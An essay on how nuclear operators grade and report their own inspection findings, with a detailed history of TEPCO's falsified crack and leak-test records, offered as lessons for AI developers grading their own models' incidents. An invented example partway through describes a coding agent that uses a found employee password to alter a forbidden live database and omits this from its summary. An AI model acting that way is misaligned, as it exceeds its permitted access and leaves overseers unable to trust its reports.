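# Nuclear Record Falsification and Reporting Thresholds as Warnings for AI Self-Grading

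## Who inspects, who grades and who reports

The company that runs a nuclear power plant, called the operator (or "licensee" in US documents), does most of the inspecting there. Its staff measure pipes, test pumps and look for cracks. They also judge how serious each finding is and whether the rules require them to report it to the government. A regulator, which in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), oversees the work. Its inspectors see only a small part of the plant themselves and depend heavily on the operator's records for the rest.

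Operators have misused or mishandled this arrangement more than once. In Japan, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) falsified inspection records. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, corrosion ate a cavity into a reactor's steel lid while leak readings stayed within limits. At Hamaoka, also in Japan, the problem was the choice of earthquake data, and it came to light only in 2026.

Developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, are in a comparable position. When a model misbehaves, the developer's own staff often find the problem and grade its severity. A severe grade can lead to a pause, a delayed release or a report to government. This is self-grading, in which the party that decides the grade would also bear the consequences of a severe one.

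### How much a regulator can see

Under US law, the NRC writes the rules, licenses plants and inspects them, while the operator is primarily responsible for running its plant safely. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, reported that plant staff typically wrote several thousand condition reports a year, each describing something that needed attention. Inspectors had time to follow up only some of them, so the NRC concentrated on the equipment that mattered most for safety.

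Most of what operators write down about their plants is still never examined closely by outside inspectors. Under NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the inspection procedure in force since September 2026, inspectors follow up seven to nine issues a year in depth at each site, which takes them 90 to 110 hours. Twice a year they also search the operator's databases for trends. If the staff at one site write 3,000 condition reports a year, the low end of GAO's "several thousand", nine in-depth reviews would cover 0.3% of them. That figure is rough, because GAO's count is more than twenty years old and the inspectors stationed at the plant sample other reports in their daily work.

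In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to reduce inspections of nuclear plants. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, had proposed cutting routine inspection from 2,018 hours a year per site to 1,245, a 38% cut. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the same percentage for the overall reduction. The case for the cut was that, across the industry, events that could have led towards an accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years and unplanned reactor shutdowns had roughly halved. King, the agency's executive director for operations, also listed the drawbacks, including that "some latent issues may be missed".

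The same decision raised the threshold for including minor problems in public inspection reports. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* states that, as a result, an unknown share of deficiencies "will now only appear in the licensee Corrective Action Program", the operator's own system for logging and fixing problems. NRC staff had also wanted to drop the regular team inspection that checks how well those systems work. Crowell objected, and the commissioners kept a reduced version. Under the changes described in Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, the team shrinks from four people to two, visits every three years and covers one area instead of four.

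The law gives some protection to a regulator that can't check everything. NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), cited as 10 CFR 50.9, requires that whatever an operator tells the NRC, or has to keep on file, be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The agency can fine operators who break the rule, and in fiscal year 2003 it proposed penalties totalling $120,000 against two of them. When GAO criticised the NRC over Davis-Besse, the agency replied that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the NRC must rely on operators for complete and accurate information. GAO added a passage on the duty but held that NRC oversight should not rely on it too heavily. Both had a point, because no inspectorate could read everything, and a duty to be truthful does little good when the operator's staff have not noticed a problem, or have noticed it and thought it trivial.

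### From a finding to its consequences

Five steps lie between a flaw in the metal and a repair: look, record, grade, report, act. Each depends on the ones before it.

A hypothetical plant has thousands of pipe bends, and this year's inspection plan covers forty of them. One is in a cooling pipe whose steel wall was 10 mm thick when new. If the plan had left out this bend, nothing further would happen. A technician measures the wall there with an ultrasonic gauge and gets a reading of 7.4 mm. The technician records the reading in a condition report, along with the location, the date and the gauge's identification number.

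An engineer then grades the finding as minor, moderate or serious, based on whether the pipe serves a safety system, whether a second line could take over if it burst, and how fast the wall is thinning. This pipe has a backup and has been losing about 0.1 mm a year, so the engineer grades the finding as minor.

Next, somebody has to decide whether the finding must be reported to the regulator. At US plants this is usually the shift manager's job, according to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text. The invented rules require a report on any safety-related pipe thinner than 8 mm, so the shift manager sends one. Finally, the operator schedules a replacement for the next planned shutdown. A grade of "serious" would have obliged it to stop the plant and replace the pipe at once. A costly step like this, required once a finding reaches a certain grade or limit,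 is called a triggered obligation. The company whose engineer chose the grade pays for it.

The same five steps apply to a misaligned act, meaning an action by an AI model that goes against what its developer or user intended or permitted. In an invented example, a developer testing a coding agent before release tells it to repair a broken program without touching the live customer database. The agent finds an employee's password in an old file, uses it to change the database, gets the program running, and leaves all this out of its closing summary.

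Monitoring software inspects a share of the agent's logs and flags this one. A researcher saves the log and opens an incident entry, and a review group meets to grade the incident. One member thinks the agent misread its instructions and proposes "low". Another points to the closing summary, thinks the agent hid what it had done, and proposes "high". They have no measurement that would settle the disagreement.

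The group's answer may now determine whether anyone outside the company hears of the incident. The rules will come partly from law and partly from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which findings about a model trigger which safeguards. If the group settles on "low", engineers tighten the agent's instructions and the release stays on schedule, but if it settles on "high", the developer may have to delay the release and retrain the model.

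### Thresholds, limits and grades

The pipe example used three yardsticks that are easy to confuse. A reportability threshold is how serious a finding must be before a rule requires the operator to report it to an authority. An action limit is the measured level at which a rule requires a repair, a shutdown or another costly step. A severity grade is the level of seriousness somebody assigns to a defect, an event or a model's action.

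Suppose the invented plant must report any safety-related pipe below 8 mm and must shut down for repairs if one falls below 6 mm.

| Wall thickness | Circumstances | Severity grade | Must the operator report it? | Must it shut down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 mm | No backup line; losing 1 mm a year | Moderate | No | No |
| 7.4 mm | Backup line; losing 0.1 mm a year | Minor | Yes | No |
| 5.8 mm | No backup line; losing 0.1 mm a year | Serious | Yes | Yes |

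Of the top two pipes, the first is more worrying, but the regulator hears only about the second. The grade is supposed to reflect a finding's safety significance, meaning how much it raises the chance or the harm of an accident, while the threshold and the limit depend only on thickness.

Some real rules are just as mechanical. The NRC's training manual describes the reporting rules for an operator that loses control of radioactive material. If somebody may have received more than 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) within 24 hours, the operator has a day to notify the agency. At 25 rem or more, it must do so immediately. Both figures are reporting thresholds. The plant's safety limits are action limits, so an operator that exceeds one must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees.

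Operators have little discretion over a numerical reporting threshold once the measurement is recorded, but they have much more when the threshold is defined in words. They have eight hours to report that a plant or its main safety barriers are "seriously degraded", and under the manual, they must use engineering judgment to decide whether certain other conditions count. Under such a rule, whoever grades a finding as not serious also decides that nobody needs to report it.

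The rule on complete and accurate information goes furthest in letting operators judge the significance of their own findings. Its second paragraph requires them to notify the NRC of information with a significant implication for public health and safety. But an operator violates that paragraph only if it withholds information it has identified as significant. If its engineers sincerely grade a finding as insignificant, the operator doesn't have to report it under that paragraph, although other reporting rules may still apply.

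The NRC grades some problems itself. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) describes how the agency gives each of its own inspection findings a colour: green for very low risk, then white, yellow and red. Anything above green brings extra inspection. Between 2001 and 2005 the NRC issued more than 4,000 findings and graded about 97% of them green. But the thousands of condition reports that inspectors never select for review keep the grade that the operator's staff gave them.

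### Four ways to get it wrong

Four different failures can keep a serious finding from reaching the regulator, and only one of them, a cover-up, requires anyone to lie.

Falsification means knowingly making a record untrue, or altering it to hide what someone found. For example, a technician reads 7.4 mm and knowingly writes 8.4. A record is falsified if it conflicts with what its writer knew at the time and the writer was aware of the conflict. A technician who meant to write 7.4 but hit the wrong key has only made a mistake.

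Omission means leaving a known finding out of a record or report where it belonged. The motive can be ordinary. GAO reported that staff at Davis-Besse did not always log equipment problems because the person who found one was often responsible for resolving it. In its current procedure, the NRC tells inspectors to watch for staff who repeatedly fail to document problems they know about. It also treats a shortage of reported problems from one part of the organisation as a possible bad sign.

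An under-graded report includes all the facts but assigns a lower severity than they support. For example, the engineer records the 7.4 mm reading and that the backup line is out of service, but still grades the finding "minor". To check for under-grading, an inspector can give the same evidence and scale to a competent engineer who has nothing at stake. If that person would grade the finding higher, the first engineer under-graded it, whether out of loyalty to the company, fatigue or optimism. The NRC's procedure separates this from omission by listing "wrong significance assigned" under the evaluation of problems and failure to document them under identification. Inspectors can also look for indirect signs, such as repeated decisions to use a degraded part "as is" or acceptance criteria that the operator has revised.

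By the same check, a wrong grade is an honest misjudgment if the outside engineer, given only the information the first engineer had that day, would have chosen it too. For example, the gauge may have had a fault that nobody could have noticed, and the wall was really 5.9 mm thick. But that information has to include whatever a careful engineer would have gathered, so someone who skips a second measurement for fear of the answer can't claim not to have known.

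The legal duty to be complete and accurate fits falsification and omission well, since a falsified record is inaccurate and one with omissions is incomplete. It fits under-grading badly, because an operator can hand over every fact, attach a grade that is too low, and argue that the grade was a matter of opinion.

Some cases are hard to classify as omission or falsification. Suppose the technician takes three readings at the same bend and gets 7.4, 8.1 and 8.2 mm, but the form has a single box for the result. The technician writes 8.1, which is above the 8 mm threshold, so nobody sends a report. The gauge did show 8.1, so in one sense the technician has merely left out the awkward reading. But if the box is labelled "minimum wall thickness", 8.1 is the wrong answer, and a technician who knows that has falsified the record. If the label is just "wall thickness", omission is the fairer description.

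The case is less clear if the technician sincerely believes that the gauge slipped on a patch of rust the first time, because then the technician has not knowingly told an untruth under either heading. Leaving out the 7.4 is still an omission, since the engineer needed to see that reading with a note of the doubt about it. A developer that runs a safety test on a model ten times and writes up a single run faces much the same question, and the answer again depends on whether it presents that run as the worst of the ten, as a typical one, or as the only one.

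## How TEPCO falsified its inspection records

Maintenance staff at TEPCO left cracks out of inspection records so that nobody could argue later over whether the staff should have reported the cracks. TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that they then falsified dates so that newer documents would agree with the older, incomplete ones. More than half of the cases in which TEPCO admitted wrongdoing in September 2002 involved one large component, the core shroud.

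### What a core shroud does

TEPCO ran 17 reactors: six at Fukushima Daiichi, four at Fukushima Daini and seven at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In all of them, water boiled around the nuclear fuel and the steam drove a turbine. The core shroud is a stainless steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel inside the reactor's pressure vessel. It has two functions, according to *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* (2002), by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group in Tokyo. It separates the water flowing down along the vessel wall from the water rising through the fuel. It also supports the plates that hold the fuel in position, so that the control rods can slide in freely to stop the nuclear reaction.

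Cracks in a shroud form near its welds. A crack through the full thickness of the wall can disturb the flow of cooling water during normal operation. A deep crack running most of the way round is worse, because the shroud could break there if a large pipe burst. In a 1996 report that the group cites, the NRC warned that a broken shroud could interfere with the control rods and with the spray system that cools the core in an emergency. The danger depends on a crack's depth as well as its length. At three of TEPCO's reactors, inspectors found cracks that ran almost all the way round.

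### From a voluntary inspection to 17 idle reactors

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, cracking in reactors designed by General Electric (GE) led to extensive checks. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Japanese operators agreed with the safety authority to carry out voluntary inspections, and that TEPCO hired GE to do them. TEPCO called these inspections "self-imposed". It had to keep the records but not send them to the government, an official from the regulator explained at a September 2002 meeting, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's minutes, *第３３回原子力委員会定例会議議事録（案）* (2002). Separate rules set out which faults an operator had to report.

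Two or three GE inspectors and about ten assistants usually examined a shroud, with a TEPCO assistant manager present. If they found a crack, they told a TEPCO group manager, who decided whether to inform senior officials. Company sources described this arrangement in The Japan Times' *Tepco in house probe reveals division chiefs coverup role* (2002) and said TEPCO's own investigators had found that group managers pressed GE's inspectors to delete information about cracks. The managers might have feared that telling the government about the cracks would mean shutting down the reactor for further checks.

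On 3 July 2000, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which then regulated nuclear plants, received a letter from a former GE inspector. The New York Times' *Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant* (2011) later named him as Kei Sugaoka. According to an official chronology, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), he wrote that he had had to sign a false report on a 1989 inspection at Fukushima Daiichi 1. He said the report left out six cracks in the steam dryer, which removes moisture from the steam before it reaches the turbine, and he thought they were bad enough to require a new dryer.

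The ministry telephoned TEPCO the next day and asked it to check its own report. TEPCO said it could not confirm the problem, and officials who inspected the plant that September did not find it either. In November, Sugaoka sent a second letter, about a set of wrenches lost inside a reactor.

Another year of correspondence followed. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* lists a draft reply in March 2001, written answers in August, further questions from the regulator in September and more answers on 1 October. By then the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), a new body under the reorganised ministry, had taken over the case. Only in October 2001 did it decide to ask GE, whose staff had done the inspections. Modern Power Systems reported that the case started slowly partly because the regulator could not confirm the first allegation. According to some of the magazine's sources, TEPCO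 had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment.

But GE still had its copies. In March 2002 it told NISA that other reports might also contain altered information. In May it told TEPCO of 24 more suspect cases. The number rose to 26 in June and, by the end of August, to 29, including the two cases from Sugaoka's letters. NISA and TEPCO made the matter public on 29 August, almost 26 months after the first letter.

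Four days later TEPCO announced that its chairman, its president, the executive vice president in charge of nuclear power and two senior counsellors would resign. The company later disciplined 35 people in its nuclear division. According to The New York Times, the chairman and the president then received advisory posts at TEPCO. The managers who hid cracks may have wanted to avoid a longer shutdown at one reactor, but TEPCO had to shut all 17 of its reactors for safety inspections. *Lessons Learned from the TEPCO Nuclear Power Scandal*, a presentation by Kuroda, one of the company's communications managers, listed a possible power shortage in the summer of 2003 among the consequences.

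### The 16 cases that TEPCO called inappropriate

TEPCO published a table of all 29 cases with its final report in September 2002. The first section, *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)*, covers nine core shrouds and seven other parts. The second covers 13 cases in which the company found nothing inappropriate.

Accounts of the scandal disagree on the number of reactors involved. In its first announcement, TEPCO (2002) reported "29 cases at 8 units". The table includes 13 reactors: all ten at the two Fukushima plants, plus Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1, 2 and 5. The 16 inappropriate cases occurred at 11 of them. The figure of eight may be a mix-up, since The Japan Times reported at the time that eight reactors might still contain cracked parts.

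The 16 cases sort into six methods. Some cases involved more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 16.

| What TEPCO did | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left cracks out of the Japanese-language report | 10 | Fukushima Daiichi 3: cracks almost all the way round the shroud, 1994 |
| Gave the ministry a false date of discovery | 5 | Fukushima Daiichi 1: jet pump cracks found in September 1996, dated November |
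| Asked for changes to a contractor's report or data | 4 | Fukushima Daini 1: data sheets moving 1993 repairs to 1995 |
| Left earlier findings out of a report that the ministry requested in 2001 | 3 | Fukushima Daini 4: signs of cracks in the shroud, found in 1995 and 1998 |
| Physically hid a crack or a repair | 2 | Fukushima Daiichi 1: clamps painted black |
| Kept quiet about a defect during a repair or an official inspection | 2 | Fukushima Daiichi 5: a loose bolt in a newly fitted cover |

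TEPCO's most common method was omission, which required no forgery. In six of the nine shroud cases, the English-language report mentioned cracks or signs of cracks, while the Japanese-language report did not. Anyone who read both would have noticed the difference, but a Japanese official was more likely to see only the Japanese one.

TEPCO usually falsified dates later, when it decided to tell the ministry about an old crack. At Fukushima Daiichi 4, inspectors found a crack in 1992 in a housing for instruments that monitor the core. TEPCO reported it in 1997 with a false date of discovery, because the true date would have shown that the crack had gone unreported for five years. It also asked the manufacturer to revise the data to match, then made further changes to hide the revision. This looks like the case that Hitachi described to Modern Power Systems. A Hitachi spokesman said that a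 senior official in its nuclear design division had agreed to delete records of the cracks because TEPCO was a client.

In 1993 inspectors at Fukushima Daiichi 1 found a crack in the core spray sparger, a pipe that sprays water onto the fuel in an emergency. Workers fitted four clamps to the pipe and painted them black so that nobody would notice them. They fitted new clamps in 1996 and 1997. TEPCO reported the crack in 1999, with a false date.

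TEPCO used almost all of its falsification methods at Fukushima Daiichi 2. In 1994 it reported and repaired one set of cracks that ran almost all the way round the shroud, but left the others out of the Japanese report. Inspections in 1995 and 1996 found more cracks almost all the way round, and again TEPCO did not report them. In 1998 the ministry received an anonymous tip about the cracks and sent inspectors. Before they could compare the records, TEPCO asked for the cracks to be removed from the English-language report so that it would match the Japanese one. When the ministry inspected the old shroud after its removal, a metal plate at the base of the stand hid the cracks.

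That episode, two years before Sugaoka's letter, shows that an inspector gains little from comparing two documents if the operator can edit both. GE's copies were decisive in 2002 because TEPCO could not destroy them.

The dates in the table also conflict with TEPCO's first account, which placed the problems between the late 1980s and the early 1990s. In its October 2001 answer to a ministry request for its shroud inspection plans, the company left out signs of cracks that it had already found at Fukushima Daiichi 4, Fukushima Daini 2 and Fukushima Daini 4. The omissions continued even though TEPCO had been under investigation for more than a year and was then answering the regulator's questions about Sugaoka's allegations.

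### The 13 cases that TEPCO cleared

TEPCO's investigators, led by an executive vice president, compared GE's documents with the company's own and interviewed about 70 people, around 50 of them employees. In its *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002), TEPCO admitted "systematic and inappropriate management" of inspections and repairs over a long time, but the company itself decided which of the 29 cases counted.

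It is easy to see why four of the 13 cases were cleared. Three involved cracked bolts, which TEPCO had replaced and told the ministry about, and the fourth involved the lost wrenches. TEPCO itself had decided that it didn't need to report the other nine to the ministry. Six of those nine concerned gaps and worn wedges in jet pumps, which drive water through the core. TEPCO wrote that such wear did not affect how the pumps worked.

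This may well be right. Worn wedges could be as harmless as TEPCO said, and a company that reported every worn part would overwhelm its regulator with reports. But elsewhere in the same documents, TEPCO blamed the scandal on the "mistaken idea" that staff need not report a problem as long as it did not affect safety. TEPCO therefore accepted in the nine cases the same reasoning it had condemned in the 16.

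TEPCO called a case inappropriate if staff had hidden a finding or altered a record, but let the decision stand if they had simply judged a finding too minor to report. Its investigation could therefore catch falsification and omission but was badly suited to catching findings that staff had graded too low. An outside engineer could not regrade the findings from the table either, because it contains no crack lengths, depths or amounts of wear.

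One of the nine entries appears to contain a copying error. In 1996, inspectors at Fukushima Daiichi 6 found signs of cracks in a jet pump's sensing line, a thin tube used for measurements. TEPCO's stated reason for not reporting them is that gaps and worn wedges do not affect the pump. The same sentence appears in the entries on wedges, and it is irrelevant to a cracked tube. The cracks may have been trivial, but the published entry contains no applicable reason for clearing the case.

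The regulator, NISA, did its own sorting, which gives TEPCO's some support, although NISA started from a list of 29 cases that TEPCO had built from GE's files and submitted. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reported NISA's preliminary result of 13 September, which found no problem in 14 cases and attributed the allegations in them to differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and GE. By 1 October the number had fallen to 13. Of the other 16, NISA thought that six might have broken duties to meet technical standards or keep records. In five, TEPCO might have failed to make reports that the ministry's guidance required, or made untrue ones. The last five were poor practice. These totals match TEPCO's.

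The list was built from GE's files, so it could not include inspections by other companies. Three days after TEPCO's report, its *Additional Cases Found Regarding the Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002) disclosed eight more cases of unreported cracks, all in the pipes that recirculate water through the reactor. Toshiba and Hitachi had done those inspections. Within days, other operators disclosed cases too, including Chubu Electric, which runs Hamaoka. NISA found no false entries in this second batch of cases, but thought the operators should ideally have told the government about some of the cracks.

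### How dangerous were the cracks?

NISA announced on 29 August 2002 that the 29 cases would have no serious direct effect on the safety of the plants. It based that statement on analysis by TEPCO and GE. In June, GE had told TEPCO that none of the cases seriously affected safety, and TEPCO had asked GE for a written safety analysis. TEPCO gave NISA an outline in early August and the final version on 28 August, the day before the announcement. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center objected at the time that NISA's assessment rested on TEPCO's own calculation, and TEPCO's timeline supports this.

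Both companies had conflicts of interest. TEPCO stood to lose electricity sales if its reactors had to stop. GE had designed and inspected many of the parts and, according to Sugaoka, had him sign a false report. But their engineers knew the parts better than anyone else, so the analysis may have been sound. The published chronologies record no separate calculation by NISA, though the agency may have checked the analysis carefully in the three weeks it had.

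The finding was also limited, because TEPCO's analysis covered only suspect equipment still in use in August 2002. By then the company had already replaced several of the worst shrouds. In its September report, TEPCO went further and said that none of the 16 cases had posed a safety problem. Yet it admitted in the table that nobody had reviewed the cracks in detail for the shrouds it had replaced at Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2, 3 and 5, so it is hard to see how it could be so sure about those four.

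The reactors ran for years without a shroud failing, but this is limited evidence that the cracks were safe, because the serious danger would have arisen only if a large pipe had also burst, and none did. At most, the evidence suggests that the cracks in service in 2002 were probably not an immediate threat. For the older cracks, there is only TEPCO's word. NISA said that some cracks might breach the technical standards and that none was seriously dangerous. Both statements can be true, because Japan's as-constructed standard held old parts to the requirements for new ones.

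### The rigged leak tests

In September 2002 a newspaper reported that TEPCO had cheated on an official test of the Fukushima Daiichi 1 containment, the sealed vessel that surrounds the reactor and is supposed to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

Workers test a containment by filling it with pressurised air, closing the valves and measuring how much escapes. The safety rules at Fukushima Daiichi 1 allowed a leak of up to 0.5% a day. Because this limit was numerical and the test was part of the government's periodic inspection, nobody at TEPCO could grade a failure as minor and take no action.

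According to Modern Power Systems, the pressure would not hold in 1991, so five TEPCO employees decided to pump in compressed air during the measurement and ordered Hitachi's workers to do it. The added air replaced the air that was escaping, so the reading looked acceptable. In 1992 engineers traced a leak to a valve. Six employees had Hitachi's workers block the pipe beside it with what TEPCO's *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team* calls a stopper board. The pressure still would not settle, so they injected air again. TEPCO repaired the valve by the next periodic inspection.

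NISA judged this much more harshly than the cracks. It noted that no radioactive material had escaped, but called the deception unprecedented for a part so important to safety. It also called it "extremely malicious" because it had obstructed a state inspection. NISA planned to suspend the reactor's operation for a year. The offence under Japan's electricity law had lapsed after three years, so NISA based the suspension on the law governing reactors. TEPCO dismissed one employee and punished eight others.

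The danger is also harder to play down, because after the 1991 and 1992 tests nobody knew how much the containment leaked. With the cracks, engineers at least knew what they had found and could argue that the metal was strong enough.

TEPCO had five outside lawyers investigate, and they interviewed more than ten people at the company and several at the manufacturer about the two tests. For more than 200 leak tests at TEPCO's other reactors, however, they mainly reviewed surveys by TEPCO and the manufacturer. On that basis, TEPCO's *Final report concerning the problem of leak tests* (2002) states that there was no dishonest practice in any other leak test at its nuclear plants. In 2007 TEPCO admitted that valves had been handled improperly at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1, 2 and 3 during another kind of leak test, which checks the valves that seal off the main steam pipes. Those tests were probably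 outside the lawyers' brief, but a reader of the 2002 statement would have thought it covered them.

### What happened to the informant

Sugaoka's name did reach TEPCO. The Japan Times reported in September 2002, from unnamed sources, that on 25 December 2000 the regulator had sent TEPCO documents bearing his signature, along with records of his conversations with officials. Later that month, a committee set up by the minister to review the investigation confirmed that TEPCO had been shown his name and private details and called this "extremely inappropriate", according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission.

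According to the official chronology, Sugaoka told the ministry in August 2000 that he did not want to reveal his identity, but his second letter, sent that November, said it could name him to the parties involved. The newspapers left out this change. If the documents first went to TEPCO in December, the ministry had his permission to pass on his name. The committee still objected because the investigation did not necessarily need his name and the private details went beyond that permission.

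The consequences for him are less certain. The New York Times wrote that the disclosure effectively blackballed him from the industry. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which had no wish to protect the regulator, reported in 2002 that he had already lost his job for another reason. Both may be true, since the disclosure could still have kept him from finding another job, but the Times named no employer that turned him away.

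The committee also criticised officials for delay. It said they should have contacted Sugaoka and the people around him early on, gone to see him when the inquiry stalled, and used their legal power to demand a report from TEPCO much sooner. It also doubted whether NISA had ever meant to publish promptly. The anti-nuclear group quoted NISA as saying in its defence that it had needed time to protect the informant and had not known whether it had the right to investigate. The ministry disciplined six officials, including the head of the agency.

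Without the letter, TEPCO might have kept the falsification secret permanently. On 3 September 2002, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission asked NISA's representative whether the falsified records would have gone unnoticed if nobody at GE had spoken up, and the representative did not rule it out.

### What came out in 2007

In December 2006, after TEPCO found falsified cooling-water data at Fukushima Daiichi, the ministry ordered it to search its past inspection data. The Japan Times' *Tepco must probe 199 plant check coverups* (2007) reported that on 31 January 2007 the company admitted falsifying data to deceive government inspectors on 199 occasions between 1977 and 2002. The next day the government ordered a fuller investigation. According to an Associated Press report in Dawn, TEPCO was likely to escape punishment because the three-year limit for prosecution had passed.

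These falsifications affected 13 reactors, as many as in 2002, though not all the same ones. Unlike most of the earlier cases, they took place during inspections required by law. The worst dated from May 1992 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1. The day before a test, staff found a faulty motor in an emergency cooling pump. They altered the signals so that the pump appeared to be running when viewed from the control room, and the government's inspector passed it. Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Not Again* gives this account and also describes how staff at the same plant took measurements from the wrong side of a filter to make releases of radioactive iodine look smaller. According to Akahata's *Eradicate power companies' fraud in evading inspection of nuclear power plants*, an editorial in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, 52 of the 199 cases involved emergency cooling.

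TEPCO had already spent about five months on a general check of its nuclear records after the 2002 scandal. According to *検査データの改ざんに係る追加の報告徴収についての報告* (2007), TEPCO's report to the ministry on the new cases, the check covered 7.96 million pages and took 14,800 person-days, or about 540 pages per person per day. Partway through, TEPCO reported no contradictions or deletions in the documents it had compared.

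The review missed some cases because staff mainly checked TEPCO's inspection certificates and work reports against the contractors' reports. This could expose a crack that was mentioned in an English report but left out of the Japanese one. But if someone had rigged the control room display to show a broken pump as running, the inspector recorded what the display showed, and every later document agreed with it. The review missed other cases because they fell outside the equipment or years that TEPCO had chosen to examine.

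In 2007 TEPCO surveyed about 230 employees with inspection experience, held group discussions with about 1,900 staff, and interviewed about 60 long-serving inspectors, including retired ones. People began to volunteer what they remembered, and investigators then knew which internal papers to look for. TEPCO concluded that its staff had not felt able to raise such things in 2002. But one person said they had reported misadjusted pressure gauges on emergency cooling pumps at Fukushima Daiichi that year. TEPCO had looked into the report at the time, found no document to prove it, and taken it no further.

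After learning from GE's files that its paperwork was false, TEPCO looked for more false paperwork in its 2002 self-investigation. The page count suggests a large and serious effort, but the investigation missed some of the worst cases.

The company also graded the new cases from A to D, by how far each had undermined a legal inspection or broken the plant's safety rules. Only the faked pump got an A. TEPCO reported that it had found no falsified inspection data from after 2002 at its nuclear plants. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center doubted this, pointing out that some of the tricks relied on doctored computer programs. Somebody would have had to restore those programs for the practice to end, and that person must have known about the falsification years before TEPCO told the government. The argument is good for the programs, but it doesn't apply to a one-off deception like the pump.

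On 1 March 2007 TEPCO also disclosed that staff had never recorded an emergency shutdown at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 1992, and that a backup diesel generator there had failed in 1995, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco admits further data falsification*. Three weeks later it announced that five of the 137 control rods at Fukushima Daiichi 3 had slipped out of place during an inspection in November 1978. The reactor was supposed to be shut down, but it had probably sustained a nuclear chain reaction for seven and a half hours, according to Japan Press Weekly's *7 1/2 hour-long N-plant criticality accident concealed for nearly 30 years* (2007).

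## How reporting rules shaped what operators disclosed

TEPCO's engineers generally thought the cracks they hid were harmless, but Japanese rules made no exception for harmless cracks. Until October 2003, Japan applied an as-constructed standard, which held parts in service to the same requirements as new ones. New parts aren't supposed to have cracks, so an operator that reported a crack was also reporting a breach.

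Suppose a shroud wall is 40 mm thick and has a crack 4 mm deep. The operator's engineers calculate that the wall needs 20 mm of sound metal to survive an accident and that the crack is deepening by 1 mm a year. The shroud would then be strong enough for another 16 years. Under the as-constructed standard, it is already in breach, just as it would be with a crack 30 mm deep, so the calculation is irrelevant. Under a fitness-for-service rule, which lets a flawed part stay in use if analysis shows it is still strong enough, the operator could submit the calculation, keep the reactor running and measure the crack again later.

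### Too strict or too vague?

TEPCO named the standard as one cause of the scandal. Kuroda listed it first, ahead of the engineers' overconfidence in their own knowledge. Staff also felt a "strong sense of responsibility" to keep plants running and not to extend maintenance shutdowns, according to a company statement quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. An engineer who believed a crack was harmless could therefore expect that reporting it would lengthen the shutdown without improving safety.

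Tsutomu Toichi of the Institute of Energy Economics in Tokyo made a similar argument in September 2002, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*. He called the falsification a big mistake but blamed "excessively strict regulations". He said that such small cracks would not have required a shutdown in other countries, whereas Japanese operators had to stop their reactors even for trivial matters. He thought it was bad that companies decided for themselves, as a result, whether a crack was dangerous.

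The regulator, NISA, gave a different account, in which the rules were more vague than strict. In the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004), which it prepared for the other countries in an international convention on nuclear safety, NISA admitted three faults on the government's side: unclear procedures for operators' voluntary inspections, no worked-out criteria for accepting cracks, and penalties too weak to deter an organisation.

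The two accounts are compatible. Japan had a standard for new parts but no agreed way to judge cracks in old ones, so an engineer who found cracks in a 20-year-old shroud may not have known how officials would treat them, and had good reason not to ask. NISA found a possible breach of technical standards or record-keeping duties in only six of the 16 inappropriate cases. That number should have been higher if every crack had plainly been a breach, which suggests that the law was unclear. The Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a fitness-for-service code in 2000, so an alternative was available by then.

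Toichi may well have been right that many of the cracks were trivial. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body separate from NISA, did its own investigation and concluded that NISA's safety evaluation of the cracks in shrouds and recirculation pipes was adequate. The Commission's conclusion is better evidence than TEPCO's word, but it can't show how dangerous the cracks were in shrouds that TEPCO had already replaced without a detailed review.

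### What a strict rule leaves unexplained

A strict reporting rule plausibly explains why operators stayed silent, but it does little to explain why workers painted clamps black, since they could have disagreed with the rule without doing that.

Earlier failures to report could explain the false dates, which hid those omissions. They don't explain the falsification involving the clamps, because TEPCO hid that crack from the start and had no earlier omission to cover up. They also don't explain the rigged containment tests at Fukushima Daiichi 1, which had nothing to do with the standard for cracks.

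After the scandal, NISA told other Japanese companies, which worked under the same standard, to review their own inspection records. Some reported cracks, or signs of cracks, in shrouds and recirculation pipes, but NISA confirmed no falsification in their records of voluntary inspections. Keeping quiet about cracks was therefore common across the industry, but falsification of these records appeared only at TEPCO. This points to a cause within TEPCO that the rule can't account for, perhaps its management or its hold over contractors.

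The other companies conducted their own reviews, which weakens the comparison. TEPCO's own 2002 review missed falsifications that the company admitted in 2007, and the other companies' reviews could have missed some too.

### How Japan changed the rule

In June 2002, two months before the scandal became public, NISA asked an advisory committee to study the inspection system. The scandal sped up that work. Japan amended its reactor and electricity laws in December 2002, and the new system started in October 2003.

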